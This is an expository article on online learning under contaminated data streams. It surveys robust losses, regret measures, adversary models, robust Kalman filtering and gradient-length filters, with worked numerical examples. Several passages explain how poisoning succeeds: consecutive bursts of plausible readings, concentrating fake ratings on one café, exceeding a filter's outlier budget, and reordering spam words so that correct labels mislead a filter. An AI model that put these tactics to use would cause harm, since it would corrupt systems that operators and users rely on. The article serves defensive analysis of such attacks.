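# Online learning from adversarial data streams: how robust updating works and where it fails in deployed models

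## Updating from a stream, and what an adversary can change in it

In online learning, a machine learning model keeps changing as new data arrive, instead of learning once from a fixed collection. The term has nothing to do with the internet. A heating controller that recalibrates itself from sensor readings learns online, and so does a spam filter that adjusts whenever someone presses the "report spam" button. A data stream is the sequence of examples that such a system receives. An online update changes the model using the newest example or batch, without going back over all the earlier data.

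In *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021) mention two sources of errors in data streams: accidents such as sensor glitches, and a small number of hostile users who try to poison the stream by supplying data meant to change what the model learns. The share of corrupted examples is called the contamination rate, usually written η (eta). The same η can describe a faulty thermometer and a paid campaign of false reviews, so how much a proof establishes depends largely on what it assumes about who picks the bad examples, which ones they pick and when.

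### The update rule

Linear regression predicts a number y, the response, from a list of numbers x, the input, by means of a weighted sum w·x. Online gradient descent starts from some weights w and, after each example, moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the error on that example. If the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) is half the squared error, the rule is

w ← w + γ (y − w·x) x

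where γ is the step size and the bracket holds the prediction error. In the general version in Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) one more operation follows: if the new weights fall outside an allowed set, the algorithm replaces them with the nearest point inside it. The current weights are all that the basic rule keeps of the past.

Many systems retrain periodically instead of updating after every example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes classifiers that alternate between use and retraining on some or all of the accumulated data. An operator who retrains every night can compare the day's examples with one another, drop the suspicious ones, test the new version before release and restore the previous version if the new one performs badly. If the model updates after every example, it changes before anyone reviews the data. The order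 of the examples also matters more, because each update starts from the result of the last one. *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the l1 loss* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2020) points out that earlier robust regression algorithms needed the complete dataset to find and remove outliers. This makes them a poor fit for a stream. The operator also can't tune the step size by trial and error, because the stream passes only once.

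Nightly retraining doesn't remove the effect of poisoned examples if they stay in the archive, because the model learns from them again every night. An online update with a fixed step size gradually overwrites that effect.

### An estimate of 10

In the simplest case, x is always 1 and the model is a single number. Suppose the estimate is 10, which is also the true value, and the step size is 0.1. Then an outlier arrives, a reading of 1000 that is far from the pattern the other data follow. The error is 990, and the update adds a tenth of it, 99, which moves the estimate to 109. If every later reading is exactly 10, it takes 44 of them to bring the estimate back within 1 of the true value. A step size of 0.01 would have cut the jump to 9.9, but the model would then take about ten times as many readings to follow a genuine change in the temperature, known as drift.

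Now replace the squared loss with the absolute error. The rule becomes

w ← w + γ sign(y − w·x) x

where the sign is +1 if the reading lies above the prediction and −1 if it lies below. The reading of 1000 moves the estimate from 10 to 10.1. A reading of 11 would have done the same, and so would a reading of a million. Absolute error is a robust loss, meaning one that limits how hard a large error pulls on the model. Huber's loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is another: it behaves like squared error for small mistakes and like absolute error for large ones. It needs a threshold between the two, which absolute error does not, and Pesme and Flammarion count that in favour of absolute error.

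An update rule has bounded influence if any single example can move the model only by a limited amount. The absolute-loss rule has this property for the response y, however extreme y is. It doesn't have it for the input x, because the length of the step is γ times the length of x. Someone who submits a very large x can therefore cause a very large step, unless the operator caps the length of the inputs.

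Bounding the influence of each reading also doesn't protect the estimate from a large number of bad readings. Under the absolute loss, 100 consecutive readings of 20 each move the estimate by 0.1, taking it from 10 to 20. The squared loss does worse here, with the estimate passing 19 after only 22 readings. None of these readings looks absurd, and a filter (a rule that discards an example or an update before the model learns from it) that removed everything above 50 would pass them all.

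The false readings moved the estimate this far because they were consecutive. If honest readings of 10 come in between, each pulls the estimate back down by 0.1, and the estimate stays near 10 as long as the honest readings keep a majority throughout. This agrees with an exercise in Orabona's textbook, in which the best fixed guess for a sequence is its median under absolute loss and its mean under squared loss. Statisticians express the difference as a breakdown point, the contamination rate above which an adversary can drive a method arbitrarily far off. It is zero for the mean, since one large enough reading suffices, and one half for the median. These figures apply to a whole dataset, but an online estimate with a fixed step depends mostly on recent data. In a day of 10,000 readings, a burst of 100 false ones is a contamination rate of only 1 percent, yet it still takes the estimate to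 20 for a while.

Shrinking the steps over time helps against late bursts. A running average gives the t-th reading a weight of 1/t, so after a thousand readings of 10, a reading of 1000 moves it by just under 1. Genuine drift moves it just as little. Many practical methods instead set the step from the size of past errors, but van Erven and colleagues describe how one huge error then shrinks the steps for all the data that follow. For example, if the step is inversely proportional to the square root of the sum of squared errors so far, a single error of 990 after 100 errors of size 1 cuts the step to about a hundredth of what it was. The smaller steps also slow recovery from the outlier itself.

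### Regret, and regret on clean data

Theorists usually judge online algorithms by their regret. This is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model, chosen afterwards with the whole stream in view:

Regret(T) = Σ loss_t(w_t) − min_u Σ loss_t(u), with both sums running over rounds t = 1 to T

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. Regret is appealing as a measure because it doesn't require statistical assumptions about the data. Orabona opens with a guessing game in which an adversary picks numbers between 0 and 1, even after seeing the learner's guess, and the learner's loss is the squared error. Guessing the average of all past numbers keeps regret below 4 + 4 ln T on any sequence. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 41, or 0.004 per round.

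This bound does not protect against poisoning, because false entries also change the best fixed guess to which the learner is compared. Suppose every honest number is 0.2 and four entries in ten, evenly spread, are false and equal to 1. The running average settles near 0.52, which is also the best fixed guess for the polluted sequence, so the bound still holds. But the learner's squared error on each honest round is then 0.32 squared, or about 0.10. Over 6,000 honest rounds that adds up to roughly 614, while a constant guess of 0.2 would have had no error on those rounds.

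Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, stress the same distinction for regression. Robust learning aims to predict the uncorrupted responses, so they use clean regret, which measures performance against uncorrupted data only. Ordinary least squares would be a good method if the aim were to fit the responses as they arrive, corruptions included.

Researchers count the learner's loss in two ways. Van Erven and colleagues add up losses over the honest rounds and leave out the corrupted ones. Chen and colleagues count every round, but compare each prediction with the noiseless response an honest source would have given. For the same predictions in the example above, the first count gives about 614 and the second about 1,024. The second makes sense for a garbled thermometer reading, since the room still had a true temperature, but less sense for a review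 by a customer who never existed. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) uses the same idea for a learner that chooses among options. The learner incurs the true loss but observes only a corrupted version of it.

Regret is also a flawed measure when the adversary reacts to the learner, because it scores the benchmark on the losses that actually occurred. If Tuesday's false ratings depended on what a recommender displayed on Monday, a different recommender would have received different ratings. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret, which scores the benchmark on the losses its own choices would have provoked. They studied bandit problems, where the learner sees the outcome only of the option it picked. In this setting, no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds,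 T, against an adversary with unlimited memory. If the adversary's memory is bounded, their method can convert an algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret.

### A ladder of adversaries

The weakest useful assumption about bad data is that the corruption is independent. Pesme and Flammarion model each response as the true weighted sum plus ordinary noise and an extra error b, which is zero with probability 1 − η and can otherwise take any value. Because b is independent of the input and the noise, an adversary cannot target particular data points. A transmitter that occasionally garbles a digit could produce such errors. Under this assumption, the absolute-loss update converges to the true weights even when the errors are huge and frequent.

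In random-location contamination, the adversary chooses the content of the bad examples but not their position. In Chen and colleagues' version, an input arrives, the learner predicts, and the response is then corrupted at random with probability η. If it is corrupted, the adversary can replace it with any response, having seen the input and the whole history. Otherwise, the learner sees an uncorrupted response with ordinary noise. This is an online form of the contamination model that Huber introduced in 1964.

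With chosen-location corruption, the adversary, instead of chance, determines which examples are corrupted. The adversary also chooses what they contain, within a budget. The budget may be a share η of the data or, as in the work of van Erven and colleagues, a maximum number of outliers k. Chen and colleagues show that accurate prediction can become impossible in this setting even with a single input variable.

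In a stream of 1,000 ratings, 50 of them for one café, a contamination rate of 5 percent means that 50 ratings are corrupted. If those 50 are chosen at random, about two or three of them will be for the café. An adversary who chooses which ratings to corrupt can corrupt all 50 of the café's ratings and no others. The contamination rate over the whole stream is the same in both cases, but the local contamination rate, the share of corrupted examples among those that bear on the café, rises from about 5 percent to 100 percent.

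Two further questions apply at every level of the ladder. The first is whether the adversary can alter inputs or only responses. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) expresses such limits by giving each alteration a weight and capping the average weight per example at 1. A forbidden alteration has infinite weight. If changing a label has weight 1/η and changing an input has infinite weight, the adversary can only flip labels, up to a share η of them. An adversary that can also rewrite inputs is much stronger, because it can move an error that fell by chance where it was harmless to a place where it does damage. In Chen and colleagues' online model, the adversary selects the inputs, but in an uncorrupted round the learner still receives a genuine response to the selected input.

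Adversaries also differ in what they see before they act. An adaptive adversary first sees the data or the model's earlier behaviour. Some papers assume an adversary that sees more. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), the adversary chooses its corruption after observing both the learner's current action and the uncorrupted feedback to that action.

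### "Oblivious" has several meanings

Authors often call the weaker kind of adversary oblivious, but they define the word differently, so a reader who applies one paper's definition to another will misjudge what a theorem covers. Two other relevant papers are *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026), which uses one corrupted recording to estimate how a system evolves, and *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023), which is about learning from expert advice.

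| Source | What an "oblivious" adversary has to settle blindly | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pesme and Flammarion | Position and size of every error, independently of inputs and noise | Make the errors as large as it likes |
| Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi | Only which time steps are corrupt | Fit the false values to the data |
| Blanc and Valiant | A rule for altering examples, before anyone draws the sample | Let the rule depend on the content of each example |
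| *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* | The whole sequence of losses, in advance | Choose every loss in the sequence, but not react to the learner |

The third row needs care because the title of Blanc and Valiant's paper suggests that the distinction hardly matters, but their theorem covers only a fixed sample of independent draws from one distribution. It does not cover a stream whose later entries depend on the model's earlier answers. The theorem shows that if an algorithm withstands the oblivious adversary, then running it on a random subsample of a much larger sample withstands the adaptive one. Their bound on the larger size grows with the fourth power of the original size. Their oblivious adversary is also strong, because its rule may single out one rare kind of input and corrupt every example of it, provided these make up at most a fraction η of the data. The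 equivalence therefore does not justify treating an attacker who picks a target as if the errors fell independently. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) likewise ranks Huber's model below the oblivious one, as a weaker case in which the adversary has to choose the corrupted points independently of one another.

### What a user controls

Someone with an ordinary account on a deployed system can choose what inputs to submit, what labels or votes to give, when to send them, and how many accounts to use. They can't directly edit the weights or the training code, and they usually can't edit other people's data.

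An attacker who controls only the inputs can still corrupt what a model learns. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which contains the same words in a different order. The recipient correctly marks the harmless message as legitimate, and a filter that only counts single words learns to let the later advertisement through. Careful labelling by hand stops an attacker from changing the labels, but it would not prevent this attack, because every label is already correct. In a system that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the same person may supply both the input and the label.

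The model's decisions also affect which feedback it gets. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's textbook gives the example of a spam filter that receives user feedback only on messages that reached the inbox. If poisoning leads such a filter to block legitimate mail, few people will see the mistake and correct it.

The 100 unremarkable readings caused a shift from 10 to 20 because of their timing. Timing works differently under periodic retraining, where the spammer has to send the preparatory messages before the filter next retrains and the campaign afterwards. Between updates, anyone who can use the product can probe it by sending test inputs and observing the outputs.

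A determined user is therefore closer to chosen-location corruption than to corruption decided by a coin toss. Such a user decides which café to review, what to write and on which day, and can watch the ranking respond. The user cannot see everyone else's data and usually cannot delete it. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) models an attacker of this kind, who inspects an honest sample and then adds points to it, and notes that security researchers commonly call this data poisoning. To reach a contamination rate of η, the attacker has to add η/(1 − η) times as many examples as there are honest ones. With 1,000 honest ratings, a rate of 10 percent takes 111 false ratings, and 111 accounts if the operator accepts one rating per account. At a café with 20 honest reviews, the attacker needs 21 false ones for a majority.

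## Proofs for outliers that are independent of the data

Under independent corruption, the absolute-loss update recovers the true weights of a linear regression even when most of the responses are corrupted. In the notation of Pesme and Flammarion, who proved this, each response is

y = ⟨x, θ*⟩ + ε + b

where θ* stands for the true weights, ε for ordinary noise with standard deviation σ, and b for the corruption, which is non-zero with probability η. Inputs and noise follow normal (Gaussian) distributions centred on zero. The corruption can follow any distribution, even one with an infinite mean. Every example is a fresh, independent draw, and the true weights never change.

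### The update, the average and the smoothing

The algorithm applies the absolute-loss update with step sizes γ_n = γ_0/√n, so by the 10,000th example the step size is a hundredth of its initial value. It outputs the average of all the weights so far, which it can update after each example. The latest weights keep jittering because the length of a step doesn't depend on the size of the error, and averaging cancels much of this jitter. The algorithm requires neither σ nor η, only a rough estimate of the input vectors' length to choose a sensible γ_0.

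The absolute loss has a sharp corner at zero error, which normally makes for slow convergence: general theory gives an excess loss that shrinks like 1/√n. Pesme and Flammarion get 1/n because the randomness in the data rounds off the corner. When the weights are close to θ*, the noise makes the error positive about as often as negative, so the pushes from different examples nearly cancel. In a stream without corruption the expected loss works out as

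f(θ) = √(2/π) · √(σ² + D²)

where D² is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and ⟨x, θ*⟩. If D is small compared with σ, this curve looks like the squared loss, and if D is large it looks like the absolute loss. Independent corruption leaves the curve smooth, with its lowest point still at θ*, but makes it flatter there by a factor of 1 − η̃. The quantity η̃ (eta tilde) is the effective outlier proportion, which is always below η.

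After n examples with d input variables, the leading term in the expected D² of the averaged weights is, up to a constant,

σ²d / ((1 − η̃)² n)

Other terms, which depend on the starting point and the step size, also shrink like 1/n apart from logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the size of the outliers only through η̃, so it stays finite however large they are. It holds for any contamination rate below 1, but a high rate slows learning. If 90 percent of the responses contain huge errors, 1/(1 − η̃)² is about 100, so making the leading term as small as it would be on a clean stream takes about 100 times as many examples. Someone who knew which examples to throw away would need only ten times as many. Whether any online method can match that is an open problem.

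### The effective outlier proportion

Pesme and Flammarion define

η̃ = η · (1 − E[exp(−b²/2σ²)])

and write the expectation as if it ran over all values of b, including the zeros. That can't be what they mean. Read literally, the formula gives 0.04 when η is 0.2 and the outliers are enormous, although a fifth of the responses are then useless. Their proofs settle the matter. The flattening factor at θ* is the average of exp(−b²/2σ²) over all examples, which equals (1 − η) plus η times the average over the corrupted ones. This matches 1 − η̃ only if the expectation in the definition covers corrupted examples alone. With that reading and η = 0.2, the values are as follows.

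| Size of every non-zero b | η̃ | Factor 1/(1 − η̃)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| σ | 0.079 | 1.18 |
| 3σ | 0.198 | 1.55 |
| Far larger than σ | 0.200 | 1.56 |

Errors much smaller than the ordinary noise do almost no harm, and beyond about 3σ the size of the errors hardly matters. Pesme and Flammarion add that small errors are harmless only if they are independent of the data. Someone who shifts many responses slightly, in a direction that depends on the input, can still change the weights.

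### Where the proof needs independence

If the current weights equal θ*, the prediction error on the next example is ε + b, and the average update to the weights is proportional to E[sign(ε + b) x]. Because b and ε are independent of x, this equals E[sign(ε + b)] · E[x], which is zero whatever the first factor is, because E[x] = 0. For example, if nine in ten responses are 1,000 too high, the sign is almost always positive, and the update then adds γx. Since x points in one direction as often as in the opposite one, these updates cancel on average even though most responses are corrupted.

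The estimate at 10 lacked this protection because its only input was the constant 1, which doesn't average to zero. The constant term, or intercept, in most practical regression models lacks it for the same reason. If 20 percent of the responses are far too high, the absolute-loss update leaves the intercept permanently about 0.32σ too high but still estimates the other weights correctly.

Now suppose b depends on x. There is one input variable, with variance 1, and 20 percent of the responses are corrupted at random as before, but each corruption has the same sign as x. Every corrupted example then pushes the weight upwards. The uncorrupted examples push it back down more strongly as it rises, and the two effects balance when the weight is 0.26σ above its true value. It stays there however long the stream runs. At a contamination rate of 50 percent, the effects never balance and the weight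 grows without limit.

A better algorithm could reduce this error but not remove it. Pesme and Flammarion note that exact recovery is impossible against an adversary who inspects the samples before changing a fraction η of them. For example, if we estimate a single temperature from noisy readings, the distributions of readings for true values of 10 and 10 + 0.25σ overlap by about 90 percent. An adversary who can rewrite a tenth of the readings can therefore make the two streams indistinguishable, however much data we collect. For regression with normally distributed inputs and noise, the best achievable error in the weights is roughly σ(η + √(d/n)), which falls to about ση as data accumulate.

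*Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) makes the same distinction. When a constant fraction of the data is contaminated, no method converges to the truth under Huber's model or any harsher model, but convergence is possible with oblivious outliers even if they are the majority. It adds that the oblivious problem can still be computationally hard, because efficient algorithms may need more data than the problem requires in principle.

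### Experiments, and weaker assumptions

Pesme and Flammarion tested the method on synthetic data with more than half of the responses corrupted. They added 1,000 to a quarter of all responses, about 32 to another quarter, and between 1 and 10 to the remaining corrupted ones. Averaged absolute-loss updates came close to a least-squares method run without the corrupted points. Huber's loss did equally well with a well-chosen threshold. It was slow when the threshold was five times too large or too small, and when the threshold was too large it also settled on a worse answer. The squared loss was not competitive. All the errors were positive, so the experiment confirms that one-sided corruption can cancel. But Pesme and Flammarion generated the corruption to satisfy the theorem's assumption, so the results don't show how often real errors satisfy it.

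Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *A Piecewise Lyapunov Analysis of Sub-quadratic SGD*, obtained comparable rates without assuming normal distributions. The inputs can have somewhat heavier tails, and the noise can be so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite. Their analysis covers Huber's loss and related losses, and it allows the constant step sizes that practitioners need for a model to keep following drift. With a constant step size, the weights keep fluctuating around the true weights. The pattern of fluctuation quickly becomes stable, and its average differs from the true weights by an amount roughly proportional to the step size. *First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise* (2024) extends the independent-noise assumption beyond regression, to any problem in which an algorithm descends along noisy gradients.

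The regression results still require the examples to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which excludes drift and bursts of outliers. A hundred false readings in a row violate this requirement even if their values are unrelated to the inputs.

### Bayesian updating that discounts surprises

Engineers usually track a changing quantity with a Kalman filter, which estimates the quantity rather than discarding data, despite its name. The filter keeps an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. Before each observation, it predicts the observation's value, and afterwards it moves the estimate by a share of the prediction error. This share, called the gain, is large when the estimate is uncertain and small when the observation is noisy. The tracked quantity can be a vehicle's position or a neural network's weights. When it is the weights, the filter is an online learning method.

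The standard filter moves in proportion to the error, so one absurd observation can take it anywhere. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, changed this by giving each observation y a weight that depends on how far it lies from the prediction ŷ:

W = (1 + ‖y − ŷ‖²/c²)^(−1/2)

The constant c sets how large an error must be to count as surprising. The filter then divides the assumed noise variance by W², so it treats a surprising observation as a very noisy one. This method is called the weighted observation likelihood filter, or WoLF.

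For example, suppose the estimate is 10, its variance and the noise variance are both 1, and c is 4. A reading of 11 moves the standard filter's estimate by 0.5 and WoLF's by 0.48. A reading of 16 moves them by 3 and 1.4, and a reading of 1,000 moves them by 495 and 0.016. The absolute-loss update would take the same step in all three cases, whereas WoLF moves most for moderately surprising readings and hardly at all for extreme ones. A second version of WoLF uses a hard threshold, with a weight of 1 for observations near the prediction and 0 for the rest.

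Duran-Martin and colleagues proved that WoLF has bounded influence. They compare the filter's posterior after a genuine latest observation with its posterior after an arbitrary value replaces that observation, and show that the difference is bounded for WoLF but not for the standard Kalman filter. The proof doesn't require the replacement to be independent of anything. However, it covers only one bad observation after a given history, so it doesn't bound the damage from a long run of false readings. It also doesn't show that the estimate converges to the truth. In the example above, the most damaging single reading is about 15.7, which wouldn't look absurd.

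The experimenters tested the filter on randomly placed errors. In a simulated tracking task, the sensor reported twice the true position 5 percent of the time, which they liken to human error or a bug in a data-entry program. Both versions of WoLF followed the object, at about the running time of the standard filter. Of two earlier robust filters, one failed and the other succeeded but took 3.7 times as long. In a second test, a small neural network learned online from standard regression datasets, with each response having a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a random number between −50 and 50. Only the two WoLF versions beat online gradient descent on both error and speed. The experimenters tuned each method's settings on the first run of each experiment, so c suited the kind of corruption that followed. An operator could not rely on such tuning against someone who changes tactics.

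A filter that gives less weight to unexpected readings also gives less weight to readings that reflect a real change. *A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (2025) raises this objection to WoLF, arguing that the down-weighting slows the filter's approach to the new state after a sudden change that the model didn't anticipate. If the temperature in the example really did jump to 1,000, the smooth version would approach it slowly and the threshold version would reject every reading from then on.

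One remedy is to let the model open a new regime when the data change character, and return to an old one when they change back. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) showed that this makes the influence of a single extreme reading unbounded again, even when WoLF protects the estimates inside each regime. The reading can trigger a switch to a new regime, because a new regime starts out vague and so gives the reading a higher probability than the existing ones do. Their method infers regimes from short batches of observations, so that one reading can't trigger a switch, and in their tests it cut forecasting error by up to 67 percent relative to other online Bayesian methods. Larger batches give more protection but delay the recognition of real changes.

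### An earlier method based on batches

Feng, Xu and Mannor (2017) had already used batches in *Outlier Robust Online Learning*. Their method computes a robust estimate from each batch of the stream, which for regression means leaving out the largest products of input and response. It then moves a running estimate towards each batch's estimate by a step whose length doesn't depend on the distance between them. This applies the absolute-loss idea to whole batches and approximates the geometric median of the batch estimates, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.

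The method tolerates bursts, because 100 consecutive false readings spoil only one or two batches, and almost half of the batches can be arbitrarily bad. But an adversary who controls the timing can defeat it by corrupting about a quarter of the stream. In 100 batches of 100 readings, 51 false readings in each of 51 batches make up 26 percent of the data and give the adversary a majority in most batches.

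Feng and colleagues don't assume that outliers are independent of the inputs. In their regression simulations, the outliers followed the true weights with the signs reversed. Without the independence assumption, they are left with an error that doesn't vanish. Their bound contains a term that depends on the share of outliers in the cleaner batches and grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and 10 percent outliers in every batch, this term exceeds the length of the true weight vector even before counting constants, so the bound is of little use. The method did better in practice. It was tested on a large collection of Flickr photographs whose user-supplied tags were unreliable but not planted to mislead the model. It predicted tags with an accuracy of 0.36, against 0.27 for plain averaging of batch estimates and 0.23 for stochastic gradient descent.

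Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Online and Distributed Robust Regressions under Adversarial Data Corruption*, objected that the method needs the contamination rate of every batch in advance, which users can't realistically supply. For regression, Feng and colleagues suggested assuming a rate of one half when the true rate is unknown, which avoids the problem but discards much uncorrupted data.

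### Which real errors are independent

The transmitter that occasionally garbles a digit fits the independence assumption, but many other sensor faults don't. A thermometer that can't register more than 40 degrees makes errors only on hot days, and if the model's inputs include the season or the hour, those errors depend on x. The doubled positions in the tracking test also violate the assumption, because the size of each error equals the true value. In a regression, such errors would bias the weights upwards.

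Random mislabelling is a borderline case. Chance decides which labels are wrong, but if a random number replaces the true response, the error is the difference between the two and so depends on the input. This pulls the model's weights towards zero, but only weakly when the random numbers vary far more than the genuine responses. A theorem about numerical responses doesn't cover yes-or-no labels, such as spam reports. Random errors in these labels also do only mild damage if users press the wrong button less than half the time, because the average label for each kind of message moves towards the midpoint without crossing it.

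Pesme and Flammarion list detecting click fraud and fraudulent app ratings among the uses of their algorithm. The theorem doesn't support these uses, because it assumes that the outliers are independent of the data. A person paid to promote one app submits high ratings for that app, so the error depends on which app is being rated. The ratings probably also arrive in a burst.

Independence requires that the local contamination rate be the same, on average, for every kind of input, and that the errors have the same distribution of sizes and signs everywhere. Whether the errors are malicious does not settle whether this holds, since a vandal who enters random numbers everywhere may come closer to the assumption than a thermometer that fails in the heat. An operator with trusted answers for a sample of the stream can check the assumption by comparing errors across apps, senders or times of day.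 A clear difference rules it out, but finding none supports it only for the people who were supplying data when the operator took the sample.

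## Proofs for outliers whose values an adversary chooses

A proof can allow errors that depend on the input, such as paid app ratings, if it restricts the adversary in some other way. Van Erven and colleagues limit the number of corrupted rounds to k and let the adversary choose everything else. Chen and colleagues allow a constant share of rounds to be corrupted, but assume those rounds are picked at random.

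### A filter for the longest gradients

Van Erven and colleagues put a filter in front of a standard learner, such as online gradient descent. The filter uses only the gradient of the loss, the vector that the update multiplies by the step size and subtracts from the weights. For half the squared error, the gradient's length is the size of the prediction error times the length of the input. A huge outlier therefore produces a huge gradient, but nobody knows in advance how long the honest gradients will be.

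The operator supplies k, the maximum number of outliers. The filter keeps a list of the k + 1 greatest gradient lengths so far, which initially contains only zeros. Each round then goes as follows:

1. If the new gradient is longer than the smallest entry on the list, its length replaces that entry.
2. If the new gradient is longer than twice the smallest entry now on the list, the filter discards the round and the weights stay as they are.
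3. Otherwise the learner updates as usual.

The length of a discarded gradient stays on the list. Since there are at most k outliers and the list has k + 1 entries, at least one entry is an initial zero or the length of an honest gradient. The smallest entry therefore never exceeds G, the length of the longest honest gradient, so no gradient longer than 2G reaches the learner, whatever the size and timing of the outliers.

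The filter also discards some honest rounds, but the factor of 2 limits the damage. Without it, the filter would discard every gradient longer than the smallest entry. If the honest gradients grew slowly from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.001, it would discard almost all of them. With the factor of 2, the filter passes all of them once the list has filled up. In general, every discarded gradient is more than twice as long as the smallest entry and joins the list, so the smallest entry at least doubles with every k + 1 discards. At most k + 1 of the discarded honest gradients can have lengths between G/2 and G, at most k + 1 between G/4 and G/2, and so on. The lengths of all the discarded honest gradients therefore add up to at most 2(k + 1)G, however long the stream.

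To turn lengths into regret, let D be the diameter of the allowed set of weights, meaning the greatest distance between two points in it. Discarding an honest round costs at most D times the length of its gradient, so the discarded rounds cost at most 2DG(k + 1) altogether. The outliers that pass the filter have gradients no longer than 2G and can add another 2DGk. The rest is the learner's ordinary regret. For online gradient descent with a step size based on past gradients, van Erven and colleagues bound the regret over the honest rounds by

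2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2)

| Rounds T | Outliers k | Bound on regret | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,004 DG | 0.0020 DG |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6,067 DG | 0.0061 DG |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 42,204 DG | 0.042 DG |
| 100,000,000 | 0 | 20,004 DG | 0.0002 DG |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,022,004 DG | 0.040 DG |

The learner can tolerate about √T outliers, or 1,000 in a million rounds, without regret growing at a faster rate. But if 1 percent of the stream is corrupt, the bound on regret per round levels off at about 0.04 DG however much data arrives, where DG is the most the learner can lose on a single honest round relative to the best fixed weights. At 20 percent, the bound is no better than assuming that the learner loses DG on every honest round.

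### Why the cost must grow with k

No algorithm can avoid regret proportional to k. Van Erven and colleagues prove this using a single weight w between −D/2 and D/2. In each round a fair coin toss decides whether the loss is +Gw or −Gw, so a weight that does well on heads does badly on tails. Afterwards the adversary tosses another coin to decide whether to label all the heads or all the tails in the first k rounds as outliers. The same extreme weight is best in all of the roughly k/2 rounds that remain among those k, and it gains DG/2 on each. The learner can't predict the tosses and on average gains nothing, so its expected regret is at least DGk/4. It also can't infer which rounds will be labelled outliers, because the data are the same in both cases.

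For 10,000 outliers in a million rounds this lower bound is 2,500 DG. The filter's guarantee of 42,204 DG is about 17 times as high, so a better algorithm might reduce the constant but not the dependence on k.

Assuming that the losses are independent draws from one distribution usually makes learning easier, but it doesn't help here because the coin tosses already have this property. Strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction, doesn't help either. It normally reduces regret from order √T to order ln T, but outliers still add an amount proportional to k. The number of outliers that the learner can tolerate without a change in the rate therefore drops to about ln T, which is 14 for a million rounds, give or take a constant factor.

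### What the filter passes and what it misses

Suppose the estimated temperature is 10, ordinary errors are no larger than 2, and the operator has set k to 100. Then 100 false readings of 20 arrive in a row. With the squared loss, each gives a gradient of length 10. At least one entry on the list comes from a genuine reading and so is no greater than 2. This keeps the cut-off at 4 or below, so the filter discards all 100 false readings. Without the filter, they would have moved the estimate almost to 20.

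If the room really warms up to 20, the first 100 readings look the same as the attack, and the filter discards them too. The 101st gets through because by then every entry on the list is 10. An operator who sets k to 10,000 for safety may wait 10,000 readings before the model follows a sudden change. The filter also discards the first k rounds of the stream, while the list still contains a zero.

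An attacker who knows the ordinary errors can stay under the cut-off. If the smallest entry on the list is 2, a false reading of 13 passes, as do 100 such readings. The theorem covers this case because its bound accounts for up to k outliers with gradients of length up to 2G. With more than k outliers, the theorem no longer applies and the filter can fail completely. If k = 100 and the attacker sends 101 readings of a million, the last one passes because every entry on the list is then about a million. Under the step-size rule behind the bound above, that one update can move the estimate across most of the allowed range, and all later steps become tiny.

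### Weights without a limit

The diameter D of the set of allowed weights also limits the damage. If no corruption changes a gradient by more than G, a learner with bounded weights could ignore the corruption and lose at most kGD because of it, since its weights can't move farther than D. But practitioners often leave the weights unbounded, for example in logistic regression. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) studies this case. Standard learners for it can let the weights grow exponentially to quickly reach a good solution far from the starting point.

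Zhang and Cutkosky simulated such a learner for 400 rounds with the loss |w − 1|, which is smallest at w = 1. They reversed the sign of the gradient in 20 consecutive rounds, starting at round 300. The weight moved away from 1 exponentially fast, and the regret rose steeply. Reversing a gradient doesn't change its length, so no filter based on length would have caught the reversed gradients.

Their remedy is to shorten every gradient longer than G to length G and to add a penalty that grows as the weights move away from zero. When G is known, the regret against any fixed weights u is at most about ‖u‖G(√T + k), where ‖u‖ is the length of u, and they show that this is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The regret includes the corrupted rounds, on which the learner incurs the true loss but sees a false gradient. Against u = 0, the regret stays constant however much corruption there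 is, so if zero weights are a safe default, the learner never does much worse than the default. When G isn't known, the learner estimates it with a threshold that doubles only after k + 1 gradients have reached it, because at least one of these must be genuine. The bound then gains a term of (‖u‖² + G²)k. The threshold uses the same idea as the list of k + 1 lengths, but needs only constant memory.

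### When a constant share of outliers does no lasting harm

Van Erven and colleagues also found a case in which the regret per round goes to zero even if the contamination rate stays constant. The gradients must be independent draws from one distribution, and the outliers are defined as the longest ones, for example those in the longest 1 percent of the distribution. The operator knows this percentage but not the cutoff length G_p, where p is the share of inliers (here 0.99).

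A different filter estimates the cut-off from past gradients, deliberately on the low side, and passes only gradients below the estimate. It errs in this direction because a single astronomical gradient might ruin the learner for good, while discarding an honest round costs at most DG_p. The expected regret on the honest rounds is at most the learner's ordinary regret plus

DG_p (4√(2p(1 − p) T ln T) + (13/3)(ln T)² + 3)

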